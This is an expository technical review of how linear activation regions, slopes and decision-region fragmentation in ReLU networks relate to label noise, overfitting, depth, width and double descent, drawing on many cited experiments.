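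The breakpoints are where they were before training, whatever the labels. A map of the regions would therefore look the same for clean and noisy data, even though one function is smooth and the other is full of errors. The function is hard to bend where few breakpoints start. *The Spectral Bias of Shallow Neural Network Learning* (2025) points out that a ReLU network of this kind cannot bend in a part of the input space that no boundary crosses.

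When breakpoints can move, Williams and colleagues found that they gather at examples where the network's current error is large and has the opposite sign to the errors nearby. An isolated label error fits that description. If the network has learned only the average of the five targets, 0.2, its output is 0.8 too low at the mislabelled point and 0.2 too high at the other four. In Williams and colleagues' experiments on a sine wave, breakpoints clustered at the sampled points when the starting weights favoured movement, although the samples contained no added noise.

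An example can also repel breakpoints. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) uses this to explain why breakpoints cluster at some examples but not others, and adds that an example's effect can change during training.

Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, found similar movement when all the weights started very small. The breakpoints first moved to a few shared positions while the training error hardly changed, and then the error fell. A neuron's breakpoint moves easily when its weight and threshold are small. Adding 0.01 to the threshold of a neuron with a = b = 0.01 moves its breakpoint from 1 to 2, but the same change with a = b = 1 moves it only from 1 to 1.01.

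Two of their experiments are relevant to noise. In one, a network with 200 hidden neurons fitted five points whose values alternated between 1 and 0, and it usually joined them with straight lines. They report the same result for deep networks, although their theory covers only one hidden layer. In the other, the examples came from a W-shaped target, and the breakpoints gathered at the bends of the W. Their positions didn't depend on the number of examples. The network placed its regions according to the target when the samples were clean, but it had to bend at every interior point when the values alternated.

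Only training that moves boundaries can place regions where the noise is. Williams and colleagues note that the first-layer weights of large networks change considerably in practice, so these networks don't train purely in the regime where boundaries stay fixed. But their result on where breakpoints gather applies to networks with one input and one hidden layer, and they warn that it doesn't extend easily to deeper networks.

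### Networks that represent images

Some networks store a picture by mapping each pixel's position to its colour, which makes the target's frequency easy to see. Lazzari and Liu (2023), in *Understanding the Spectral Bias of Coordinate Based MLPs Via Training Dynamics*, trained four-layer networks on five photographs of 512 by 512 pixels. With two plain coordinates as inputs, the networks learned blurred versions of the photographs. Throughout training, the number of activation regions containing pixels stayed below the number of pixels, so many pixels shared a linear function.

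Lazzari and Liu linked the blur to neighbouring pixels sharing a linear region. If two pixels lie in the same region and one has to become brighter and the other darker, their training updates pull the same weights in opposite directions. They measured more of this conflict between nearby pixels than between distant ones.

A common remedy is to replace each coordinate v with sines and cosines of πv, 2πv, 4πv and so on up to 2^L πv. With this encoding, the networks learned fine detail much faster and could give each pixel a separate region. Higher-frequency encodings are also known to overfit. During training, the boundaries first approached the training points and then moved away, moving farther with higher-frequency encodings. The regions also became wider, which suggests that overfitting does not necessarily make regions smaller.

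This result counts against a simple link between overfitting and small regions, but less strongly than it might seem. The encoding spreads the pixels out. If coordinates run from 0 to 1, horizontally neighbouring pixels are about 0.11 apart with L = 4 and 1.7 apart with L = 8, so distances to a boundary aren't directly comparable between the two networks. Also, within a region, the output is linear in the sines and cosines, not in the pixel's position. With L = 8, the fastest sine completes 128 cycles across the picture, and the colour can follow it within a single region, so fast variation across the picture doesn't require short pieces.

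Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, counted regions exactly in networks with two plain inputs and between one and ten hidden layers. They trained the networks on three test functions, using 150,000 samples for Ackley's function, which has the most ripples, and 100,000 for each of the others. Any difference in region counts between the functions could therefore reflect the amount of data as well as the shape of the target. Neither Lazzari and Liu nor Plate and colleagues varied label noise, so their results can't separate the effect of noise from that of frequency.

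### Telling fine structure from noise

A single map of regions can't reliably show whether a dense patch comes from noise, because the patch could come from a wrong label, a curve or jump in the target, or boundaries that were there before training. *Collective evolution of weights in wide neural networks* (2018) shows that many arrangements of breakpoints give the same predictions, because curvature depends on the number of breakpoints multiplied by how much the slope changes at each. The function therefore doesn't determine the density. At the crest of the 5-cycle wave, where the slope has to change by about 10 over a distance of 0.01, ten breakpoints that each change it by 1 work about as well as a hundred that each change it by 0.1.

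Comparing maps for different amounts of data could be more informative, because the number of regions needed for real structure levels off once the examples resolve it, while the number needed for noise keeps growing with the data. Suppose the target is the 5-cycle wave and the network has to come within 0.01 of every training value. Without noise, about 85 pieces are enough for 1,000 examples or for 100,000. If the values have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, then about 87% of the time no straight line passes within 0.01 of three neighbouring values, so the function has to bend between them. Splitting the examples into separate groups of three gives a minimum of about 290 breakpoints for 1,000 examples and about 29,000 for 100,000.

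Maennel and colleagues' W-shaped target provides the noise-free case for a comparison of clean and noisy data. The noisy case would add errors to the same samples to test whether the number of breakpoints grows with the number of examples. The network would need movable boundaries and enough neurons for the larger data sets. Training would also have to stop before the error reaches exactly zero, because fitting every sample exactly takes more breakpoints as the number of examples grows, even when the samples are clean. The comparison would be less informative for images, because a network with hundreds of inputs may fit noise without adding regions, and the examples are usually too sparse to show the finest real variation.

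## Region changes, slopes and test error across thousands of classifiers

A large image classifier has too many regions to count, but researchers can count the region boundaries that a path through input space crosses and measure slopes at chosen images. Novak, Bahri and colleagues did both for thousands of networks in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018). Random labels raised the number of crossings, but that number was a poor guide to which networks would predict well, and slopes were a much better one.

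### Measuring slopes and neuron switches

A classifier converts its raw outputs into class probabilities, and the Jacobian is the table of slopes of these probabilities with respect to the inputs. For ten classes and a colour image of 24 by 24 pixels, it has 10 × 1,728 = 17,280 entries. The Jacobian norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and Novak and colleagues averaged it over test images. Adding small, independent random noise of standard deviation s to every input typically changes the probabilities by s times the norm.

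The transition count is the number of times neurons switch on or off along a closed path. To keep the path close to realistic images, a test image is shifted sideways one pixel at a time, with each column that leaves one edge re-entering at the other. A digit image 28 pixels wide returns to its starting position after 28 shifts, and straight segments connect each shifted image to the next. A program checks which neurons are on at about a million points along the path and adds up the changes. The count misses a neuron that switches on and off again between two neighboring points, a weakness that the adaptive search in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* later reduced.

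Two functions can have the same number of transitions but very different slopes. For example, a path from −1 to 3 and back produces six transitions on each of the two tents that fit one bad point, but the narrow tent is ten times as steep as the other.

The Jacobian norm also depends on how confident the network is. If p is the probability that the network gives the correct class, Novak and colleagues derived this approximation for the part of the norm that belongs to that class:

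norm ≈ c × √M × p(1 − p)

M is the average squared steepness of a raw output, and c lies between 1.05 and 1.41 when there are ten classes. The approximation assumes that the raw outputs are about equally steep for every class and every input. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and p = 0.01. A network with steep raw outputs can therefore have a small Jacobian norm wherever it is confident, even if it is wrong. In the tests, some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images. The images with the largest norms, however, were mostly misclassified.

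### Near the training images and away from them

Novak and colleagues trained a network with 20 layers of 200 ReLU neurons on MNIST 128 times, then measured slopes and transitions along three kinds of ellipse in the input space. One kind passed through three training images of different digits, another through three images of the same digit, and the third through random locations.

Along the random ellipses, the Jacobian norm stayed roughly constant. Along the ellipses through three training images, the norm and the density of transitions fell sharply near each image and rose again between images. They rose less when the three images showed the same digit, probably because a blend of two sevens looks more like a real digit than a blend of a seven and a two.

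The network classified every training image correctly, so confidence may explain part of the fall in the Jacobian norm, but not the fall in transitions, which don't depend on the class probabilities. In these networks, boundaries were sparser around the training images than between them, contrary to the crowding intuition. But the labels were correct, so the experiment did not test whether boundaries gather around mislabelled images. The result may also depend on the scale of the measurement. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) reports that boundaries moved away from training points during training, yet spheres centred on those points tended to contain more regions than spheres elsewhere.

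### True labels against random labels

To isolate the effect of labels, Novak and colleagues trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, one with the true labels and one with random labels. Both networks in a pair had the same architecture, optimiser and other settings. They kept only the pairs in which both networks classified every training image as labelled. Random labels raised both the Jacobian norm and the transition count.

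They made three more comparisons of this kind:

- **Data augmentation.** Training on randomly shifted and flipped copies of the images reduced the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy.
- **Type of neuron.** ReLU networks had smaller gaps than networks whose neurons level off at both ends.
- **Batch size.** Training on small batches gave smaller gaps than using the whole data set at every step.

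In each comparison, the setting with the smaller gap also had the smaller Jacobian norm. That setting also had fewer transitions in the comparisons of augmentation and neuron type, but not in the comparison of batch size.

Since only the labels differed within a pair, the random labels must have caused the extra slope and transitions. This is good evidence that memorising noise can add region boundaries along realistic paths in image classifiers, but it doesn't show that the added boundaries caused bad predictions. Entirely random labels contain no information about the true classes, so a network trained on them would have chance-level test accuracy with any number of regions. The pairs also exclude networks that were too small to memorise the random labels.

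### Networks of different sizes

For the largest comparison, Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 networks with widths from 1 to 65,536 neurons and depths from 2 to 65 layers. They also varied the type of neuron, the optimiser, the learning rate, the batch size and the scale of the starting weights. On CIFAR-10, they analysed 2,160 networks with 100% training accuracy, so each network's generalisation gap equals its test error.

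The Jacobian norm tracked the gap closely. It also did so on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and in a smaller set of experiments that included MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The transition count did not generally track the gap, either in the 2,160 networks or in 2,097 networks that had fitted at least 99.9% of CIFAR-100.

Novak and colleagues attribute this failure to network size, because larger networks have more neurons that can switch. Hanin and Rolnick's average-case theory also implies that more neurons produce more transitions, although it assumes random thresholds and these networks had none. On an ellipse centred on the origin, the weighted sum of a first-layer neuron without a threshold follows a single sine wave, so it crosses zero exactly twice. One hidden layer of 100 neurons therefore gives 200 transitions and one of 1,000 gives 2,000, whatever the labels.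 Training can change the count in later layers or along paths of shifted images, but the count still depends heavily on the number of neurons.

Random labels can therefore raise the transition count in every matched pair even though the count fails to predict test error across sizes. Some invented figures show how:

| Network | Labels | Transitions | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 neurons | true | 1,000 | 55% |
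| 1,000 neurons | random | 1,300 | 90% |
| 10,000 neurons | true | 10,000 | 45% |
| 10,000 neurons | random | 13,000 | 90% |

At each network size, random labels raise the number of transitions by 30%. But the large network with true labels has nearly eight times as many transitions as the small one with random labels, and half the error. Dividing the count by the number of neurons would separate true from random labels here, but it wouldn't show that the large network predicts better than the small one.

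The networks with the most parameters were among the best in the real experiment too. The best network had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data. Novak and colleagues conjecture that many solutions with gentle slopes fit the data in a large network, whereas a small network can fit the same examples only with extreme weights.

In *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) varied only the width of convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with up to 20% of the training labels randomly changed. As the networks widened, the test error fell, rose to a peak near the width at which they first fitted all the training data, and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. The typical slope of the raw outputs at the training images rose up to the same width and then fell. This measure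 does not include the class probabilities, so the factor p(1 − p) cannot explain the rise and fall in slope. Beyond the peak, wider networks still fitted all the false labels but had gentler slopes and lower test error, even though they had more neurons and therefore probably more region boundaries.

### Correlation and cause

A correlation across 2,160 networks shows that the Jacobian norm can help rank networks, but it doesn't show that steep slopes cause errors. The networks differed in many settings, any of which could affect slopes and errors separately. Greater width, for instance, might produce gentler slopes and also improve predictions for some other reason. Also, a network that is unsure about many test images will have a large norm and will probably make many mistakes, even if its raw outputs are no steeper than another network's. Novak and colleagues found that slopes of the raw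 outputs predicted test performance less well than slopes of the probabilities, so confidence probably contributes to the correlation.

Testing for cause requires changing the suspected cause directly. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for memorisation, though not for slopes or regions. They gave each training image an extra random label and added a small output layer to predict it from the network's internal features. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, this layer recovered about 70% of the random labels by the end of training, although the rest of the network was not trained on those labels. The features therefore contained enough detail to identify individual images.

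They then penalised the main network for features that made the random labels predictable. On ImageNet, the penalty raised the network's test accuracy by 1.5%, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, with a different architecture, even a small penalty lowered test accuracy. Memorisation was therefore harmful in one setting and useful in the other, so a correlation from just one would have been misleading. The effect of penalising slopes or transitions could also depend on the setting.

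### Recent tests of slope-based predictors

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested whether such measures help choose between trained networks. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of settings. In each of 26 groups, they used only ordinary CIFAR-10 data to pick the network that scored best on a given measure, then checked its accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered test images. They scored each choice on a scale from 0 (the smallest drop from training accuracy) to 1 (the largest).

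| How they chose the network | Average score |
|---|---|
| Smallest input slope | 0.135 |
| Best accuracy on unaltered validation images | 0.178 |
| At random | 0.394 |

Choosing networks by slope was clearly better than choosing at random, but its advantage over choosing by validation accuracy was within the uncertainty. A network can also have a small drop from training to test accuracy because it is less accurate on its training data, so a small drop doesn't imply high test accuracy. Nakai and colleagues reduced this effect by comparing only networks with very low training loss, but they chose the loss threshold after the experiment had begun.

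Their results also depended on which setting varied. For one of the architectures, many measures ranked networks about as badly as chance when only the learning rate differed, but much more reliably when only the penalty on large weights differed. *Position* (2025) raises a similar concern about measures based on the size of the weights. Small changes to the learning rate or optimiser altered how these measures developed during training but hardly changed accuracy. Neither group of experiments tested region counts, but both give reason to check any predictor under several training methods.

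### How many training examples support a region

Small regions might lead to bad predictions because each contains too few training examples to establish what the function should do there. *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (Ji, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to estimate how far to trust a network on a particular input.

They started from a standard limit on the true error within one region. If the region contains N training examples, then with probability 1 − δ the true error is at most

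training error in the region + √(log(2/δ) / 2N)

At δ = 0.05, a region with 100 correctly classified examples has a limit of 14%. With one example the limit is 136%, which rules nothing out, and with none it is infinite. In deep networks, almost all test images fall in regions that contain no training examples, so the formula is useless for them.

Ji and colleagues therefore let regions share examples. Each training example counts towards every region, with a weight that shrinks as the number of neurons in a different state grows. If P is a region's share of this weighted total, the second term of the limit becomes

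(1/P) × √(log(2/δ) / 2N)

where N is now the size of the whole training set. The limit is low when the network has classified many similar examples correctly. It applies to a smoothed error that includes neighbouring regions, which can differ from the error in the region itself. To keep the calculation manageable, they used only the network's last layer of ReLU neurons, so each of their "regions" can contain many linear regions.

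They tested the estimate on two standard image networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, and compared it with entropy, a common measure of how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes. The figures below give the chance that a randomly chosen misclassified test image has a higher risk score than a correctly classified one.

| Data and network | Sample density | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.907 | 0.914 |
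| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 0.889 | 0.890 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 0.864 | 0.856 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 0.827 | 0.859 |

Discarding the riskiest images raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 70–73% to about 90%, averaged over different cut-offs. Using entropy to choose which images to discard worked about as well. Sample density was better on average at flagging images from a different data set.

These results suggest that the number of training examples inside a region matters little. The CIFAR-10 networks classified 91–92% of test images correctly, so correctly classified images normally fall in regions with no training examples. Knowing whether the training set contained examples with similar activation patterns helped to predict errors. Even in a network with many tiny regions, most test images could have plenty of training examples in neighbouring regions.

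Ji and colleagues compared different inputs to the same network, not different networks. They suggest that networks may generalise better when more test images fall in well-supported parts of their partition, but they present this as an intuition, not a formal result. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) comes closer to comparing networks. For networks with one hidden layer, its bound on the generalisation gap depends partly on how many activation regions contain training examples. That number can't exceed the number of training examples, however many regions the network has, and in the paper's experiments it was far below the worst case after training.

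### Depth and test error in networks that fit all their data

If depth made overfitting worse by creating more regions, deeper networks should predict worse once they fit all their training data. In *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020) found that they eventually do. They trained ResNets (convolutional networks with shortcuts around pairs of layers) with 10 to 100 layers on 25,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. At each of three widths, the training loss reached nearly zero, while the test loss first fell with depth and then rose. In a fourth, narrower set of networks, the training loss did not reach zero even at large depths, and the test loss levelled off without clearly rising.

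Simpler convolutional networks without shortcuts also became less accurate beyond a certain depth. The same happened when the team trained a kernel method that corresponds to infinitely wide convolutional networks on 500 pictures of planes and trucks. Nichani and colleagues say this doesn't contradict well-known results in which deeper networks keep improving, because those networks had not fitted their training data almost perfectly.

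To explain the pattern, the researchers removed the ReLUs, which leaves a single linear region at any depth. If the network is also extremely wide, training it is equivalent to using a kernel method. The kernel compares two images by multiplying each pixel i of one by each pixel j of the other, weighting each product by a number Θᵢⱼ, and adding up the results.

In a network that averages over all pixels at the end, the weight Θᵢⱼ between pixels i and j is 1 when there are no convolutional layers. For a one-dimensional image and filters three pixels wide, each layer replaces Θᵢⱼ with the sum of itself and its two neighbours along the diagonal, counting anything beyond the edge as zero. In an image of four pixels, five layers raise the weight between pixel 2 and itself from 1 to 144, while the weight between pixels 1 and 4 stays at 1. The method compares only the average brightness of two images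 when there are no layers, and only pixels in the same position when there are very many. At intermediate depths it compares small groups of neighbouring pixels, which usually suits images better. When Nichani and colleagues fitted this linear model to ten MNIST images of zeros and ones, its loss on a set of 100 images fell and then rose with depth.

They also worked out how much label noise adds to such a model's test error. If the noise has variance σ² and the model exactly fits n examples with p inputs each, the noise adds at least σ² × n/(p − n − 1) to the expected test error, or about 1.1σ² for 10 examples and 20 inputs. How far the increase exceeds this minimum depends on how well the model's depth suits the data. In one simulation with data chosen to match a depth of 50, noise added the least error at that depth and more in both shallower and deeper networks, although all the networks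 had a single linear region. A U-shaped curve of test error against depth is therefore not evidence that the number of regions is responsible.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, asked whether the harm from depth comes from the training algorithm. They compared networks trained in the usual way with networks whose weights they redrew at random until every training image was classified correctly. Random sampling is feasible only for tiny data sets, so they used pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with at most 32 training images.

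Extra width improved the trained networks and made little difference to the random ones. Extra depth consistently made the random networks worse, and either worsened the trained networks or left them about the same. Because the random networks had never been through a training algorithm, Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. Deeper networks also had smaller margins, meaning that they were steeper relative to the size of their outputs. Peleg and Hein measured the margin by dividing a network's output at an image by the steepest slope they found at any training or test image. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, and they note that deeper networks can generalise well with enough data.

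Neither study counted regions or added label noise to its image data. Both also changed the number of neurons when they changed the depth, so a higher transition count in their deeper networks could have come from the extra neurons alone.

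## Image classifiers trained on mislabelled data

Researchers have corrupted a known share of the CIFAR-10 training labels and examined the trained networks along paths close to the training images. Networks trained on noisy labels learned functions that bent more along these paths than those of networks trained on clean labels. They had more linear regions in one architecture and fewer in another. As networks grew beyond the size needed to fit the noise, the number of regions kept increasing, while the bending and the test error fell.

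### Stepping from one boundary to the next

Checking neurons at evenly spaced points can miss small regions, so the method in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* calculates where the next boundary is. Starting from a point x and moving in a direction d, it works as follows:

1. Inside the current region, every neuron's weighted sum changes at a constant rate along the path. The program finds each sum and its rate by passing x and d through the network together, keeping the same neurons on.
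2. Each neuron would switch after a step of (threshold − sum) / rate. The program ignores switches that lie behind it and takes the smallest remaining step.
3. It moves to that boundary, works out which neurons are now on, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the region that contains the end of the path.

For example, suppose the wide tent, with breakpoints at 0, 1 and 2, feeds a fourth neuron with threshold 0.5. At x = −1, the three tent neurons would switch after steps of 1, 2 and 3. The tent is flat there, so the fourth neuron's sum is constant and it wouldn't switch at the tent's current slope. The program moves to x = 0, where the tent begins to rise with slope 1. The fourth neuron will now switch after a step of 0.5, before any of the others. Continuing to x = 3 gives boundaries at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which make six regions.

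The program always moves by at least 10⁻⁶ so that it doesn't get stuck on a boundary because of rounding errors. About 2% of the regions it found were no longer than this minimum step, so it may have skipped a few very small ones.

The team used 1,024 closed paths, each built from one training image. They shifted the image to eight positions around a circle with a radius of four pixels, then joined the eight shifted versions with straight segments. These paths are a variation on those that Novak and colleagues used. The team measured every network on the same paths.

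The main experiments used two convolutional networks, the eight-layer VGG8 and the 18-layer ResNet18. A path crossed about 78,000 regions in VGG8 and roughly four times as many in ResNet18. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, VGG8 has about 29,000 ReLU neurons and this version of ResNet18 has about 139,000, so a path crossed two or three boundaries per neuron in both. Network size therefore accounts for most of the difference in region counts.

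### Absolute deviation

The same paper introduces absolute deviation, the area between a network's output along a segment and the straight line joining the output's values at the segment's ends. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten raw outputs, one per class, so the team computed an area for each and combined the areas by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

These four functions, each running from x = 0 to x = 2, show how the measure differs from a region count:

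| Function | Regions | Steepest slope | Absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1 at x = 1, then returns to 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rises to 0.01 at x = 1, then returns to 0 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Zigzags between 0 and 0.01 in 100 equal pieces | 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Rises in a straight line from 0 to 10 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The two single peaks have the same number of regions, but their deviations differ by a factor of 100. The zigzag has fifty times as many regions as the low peak but the same deviation. The straight line is the steepest of the four but has no deviation.

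Deviation and steepness can also rank two functions in opposite orders when both bend. Of the two tents that fit one bad point, the narrow one is ten times as steep, but its deviation between x = −1 and x = 3 is 0.1, compared with 1 for the wide one. The narrow tent's area is small because it stays at zero for most of the path. Which tent predicts better still depends on whether the bad point is an error.

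### Clean labels against noisy ones

The team trained both architectures on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% noisy labels, three times per setting. For each path, they checked whether the network trained on noisy labels had more regions, or more deviation, than the one trained on clean labels. The table gives the share of paths where it did.

| Noisy labels | VGG8, more regions | VGG8, more deviation | ResNet18, more regions | ResNet18, more deviation |
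|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| 60% | 0% | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| 80% | 0% | 100% | 91% | 99% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In VGG8, fitting noise was associated with fewer linear regions on almost every path, so overfitting does not always split the input space into more regions.

Training usually increased the number of linear regions, whether the labels were clean or noisy. In VGG8, the number rose on every path with clean labels and on 96–100% of paths with noisy labels. In ResNet18, it rose on 79% of paths with clean labels and on 82–100% of paths with noisy labels.

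Data augmentation lowered the deviation of ResNet18 on every path but increased the number of regions on about 97% of them. Within a single network, paths with more regions did not reliably have more deviation. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from −0.15 to 0.27 across all the settings.

### What changed besides the labels

The clean and noisy runs used different training recipes, which weakens the comparison.

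| | Clean labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training stops when | the training loss falls below 0.19 | training accuracy reaches 100% |
| Penalty on large weights | 0.0005 | apparently none |
| Learning rate | starts at 0.1, multiplied by 0.2 every 150 epochs | starts at 0.1, multiplied by 0.95 every epoch |

The clean networks stopped training at a loss of 0.19, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.83 for the correct class, well below 1. After 100 epochs, the learning rate would still be 0.1 in a clean run but only about 0.0006 in a noisy one.

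These differences could affect deviation even if the labels were the same. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every raw output, and so doubles the deviation, without moving a region boundary or changing a predicted class. A penalty on large weights tends to reduce deviation. Some of the extra deviation in the noisy networks may therefore come from weights that the clean recipe would have kept smaller.

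Comparing only the noisy runs avoids most of this problem, because they used the same training recipe. In both architectures, the networks trained on 80% and 100% noisy labels had the most deviation. The measure did not distinguish 40% from 60% noise in VGG8, or 60% from 80% in ResNet18. Noisier labels probably took more epochs to fit, so training time may still have differed.

The training recipe's effect on region counts is harder to predict. Scaling the last layer doesn't change the counts, but changing the learning rate can, as Hanin and Rolnick found in small networks. The recipes differed in the same way for both architectures, but the counts moved in opposite directions. This difference in recipes could explain both results only if it affected the two networks differently, though it could still explain one of them.

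Novak and colleagues' matched pairs of networks are better evidence on this point because only the labels differed within a pair. Random labels raised the number of transitions. However, those networks were fully connected, and all of the true labels were replaced with random ones. Training VGG8 on clean labels with the recipe used for noisy labels would show whether the noise itself lowers its region count.

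### Wider networks with 20% noisy labels

The team's experiment on network size doesn't have this weakness, because they trained every network in the same way and with the same share of noisy labels, 20%. The networks were versions of ResNet18, trained on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs without data augmentation, batch normalisation or a penalty on large weights. The width of the first layers ranged from 1 to 64, and later layers widened in proportion.

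| Width | Training error | Test error | Absolute deviation | Region density along the paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | above 30% | falls | low | rises |
| 4 to 16 | falls to zero | rises to its peak | rises to its peak | rises |
| 16 to 64 | zero | falls | falls | rises |

Every network of width 16 or more fitted all the noisy labels. The widest network had the most regions, but it had less deviation and lower test error than the network of width 16. Neighbouring regions must therefore have computed more similar functions in the wider networks.

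The steady rise in density may just reflect the number of neurons. A network of width 64 has four times as many neurons as one of width 16, and the paper does not report density per neuron. The experiment therefore can't show whether noise requires more regions in a wide network. It does show that a network can gain regions without overfitting more harmfully.

Deviation also correlated with test error more strongly than density did across all the architectures, data sets and noise levels in the paper. Networks with about the same density had very different test errors. But deviation was usually highest where the labels were noisiest, and noisy labels raise test error directly, so a good part of this correlation could come from the noise itself. The width experiment is more convincing because the noise stayed fixed.

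### Around a mislabelled image

An average over many paths can hide what happens at mislabelled images. Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) measured clean and mislabelled images separately in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*. They trained convolutional networks of widths 1 to 64 for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels, again without common techniques that might smooth the function.

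To explore the surroundings of an image, they removed progressively more of its fine detail and joined the successive versions into a path. The longest paths had seven steps. All versions kept the image's training label, even if it was wrong. Along each path, the team measured:

- how often the network predicted the training label
- the training loss
- the slope of the loss with respect to the image
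- how quickly that slope changed, which they estimated by comparing an image with slightly recoloured copies.

The smallest networks had high training error. They fitted mostly clean images and almost none of the wrong labels. The networks first fitted all the training data at a width of about 15, and the test error peaked near that width. The loss along the paths, its slope and its curvature also peaked near that width around both clean and mislabelled images, but the peaks were considerably higher around the mislabelled ones.

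The widest networks' functions were nearly flat around both correctly labelled and mislabelled images. They confidently predicted the wrong label for a mislabelled image and for its altered copies. This contradicts a common picture of harmless overfitting, in which the function spikes narrowly at each wrong label and immediately returns to the correct prediction.

Like the Jacobian norm, the slope of the loss can be small just because the network is confident. With two classes, the slope of the loss equals 1 − p times the slope of the gap between the raw outputs, where p is the probability the network assigns to the training label. At p = 0.999, the slope of the loss is a thousandth of the slope of the gap.

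But confidence is probably not the whole explanation, because Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman found that the raw-output slopes in similar networks also rose to a peak and fell. The predictions also show that the wrong label extends to the altered copies, however steep the outputs are.

The pattern also appeared without artificial noise. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, test error and loss slope both peaked near the width at which the networks first fitted the data. The peak could reflect the difficulty of learning CIFAR-100's classes, which have only 500 training images each. Gamba and colleagues also saw the rise and fall in ResNets with batch normalisation and data augmentation, and in transformers that translated between languages. In the ResNets, test error peaked before the networks could fit all their training data.

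*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed using the curvature of the loss at individual examples to find mislabelled data, and that corrupted examples can have high curvature. This is compatible with flat surroundings in very wide networks, since a mislabelled image can have higher curvature than the clean images even when both values are small. The difference should be easier to see in networks near the interpolation threshold.

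### Decision regions near the interpolation threshold

Pictures of overfitted classifiers often show decision regions, which are connected sets of inputs with the same predicted class. These differ from linear regions. Suppose the wide tent predicts "yes" wherever its output is above 0.5. It has four linear regions but three decision regions, with edges at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, where no neuron switches. In a large network, one decision region usually contains many linear regions. A single linear region can also contain inputs with several different predicted classes, as Zhang and Wu found with handwritten digits.

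In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) plotted decision regions on planes that each pass through three CIFAR-10 training images. They trained ResNet-18 at widths from 1 to 64 for 4,000 epochs with data augmentation, using either clean labels or labels that were 20% wrong. For each network, they counted the connected regions of each class on 1,000 planes and called the average count the fragmentation score.

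With noisy labels, fragmentation peaked sharply near width 10, where the test error also peaked. At that width, small patches of other classes surrounded correctly labelled images, even when all three images on the plane belonged to the same class. Much of this fragmentation had disappeared by width 20, and at width 64 the regions were large and smooth. With clean labels, fragmentation had a smaller peak at about width 7, but the test error had no clear peak there.

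At width 10, the networks fitted most of the correct labels but not all of the wrong ones. Training error reached zero only at a larger width. Fragmentation was therefore worst at a width slightly too small for the networks to fit all the noise.

Decision regions thus match the popular picture of overfitting better than linear regions do. They broke into many pieces in the networks that overfitted most harmfully, but merged again in wider networks that still fitted the wrong labels. In the similar experiment on ResNet18, linear region density kept rising instead. A plot of coloured class regions therefore does not indicate how many linear regions a network has.

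How fragmented the decision regions are also depends on the inputs examined and on the architecture. The regions were smooth and nearly uniform on planes through images with shuffled pixels, which are far from any real photograph. Fully connected networks had much more fragmented regions than convolutional ones, so results from one kind may not apply to the other.

### Necessary errors and unnecessary fragments

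To fit a mislabelled image, a network must assign it the wrong class. The network may also misclassify other inputs, even though fitting the label doesn't require it. Somepalli and colleagues asked which of these two kinds of error causes the peak in test error.

Researchers measured the distance from each of 5,000 images to the edge of its decision region, averaged over ten random directions. Above width 10, the typical distance grew as the networks widened, both for all images and for the mislabelled images alone. The mislabelled images lay very close to an edge at width 10 but near the centre of their regions at width 64. The regions of wrong predictions around them therefore expanded as the test error fell. If these regions were the main cause of test errors, the error should have risen.

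A larger pocket can still do little harm because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and in a space with that many dimensions new photographs are seldom close to any particular training image. The theory of harmless overfitting relies on the same property. The measurements agree with its prediction that errors stay local, but not with the idea that each wrong label occupies only a tiny spike.

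The fragments also changed from one training run to the next. Somepalli and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starts and compared their predicted classes at 2,500 points on each of 500 planes. Agreement was high for narrow and wide networks but fell sharply near the interpolation threshold. Even away from the threshold, two standard ResNet-18s trained on clean labels with a common recipe agreed at only about 84% of the points. The wrong labels were the same in every noisy run, so fitting them can't require an error that only some of the runs make.

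If the fragments vary randomly between training runs, averaging many networks should remove them. For example, if each of 33 networks independently has a 30% chance of misclassifying a point, a majority will misclassify it less than 1% of the time. Errors that every network makes would remain.

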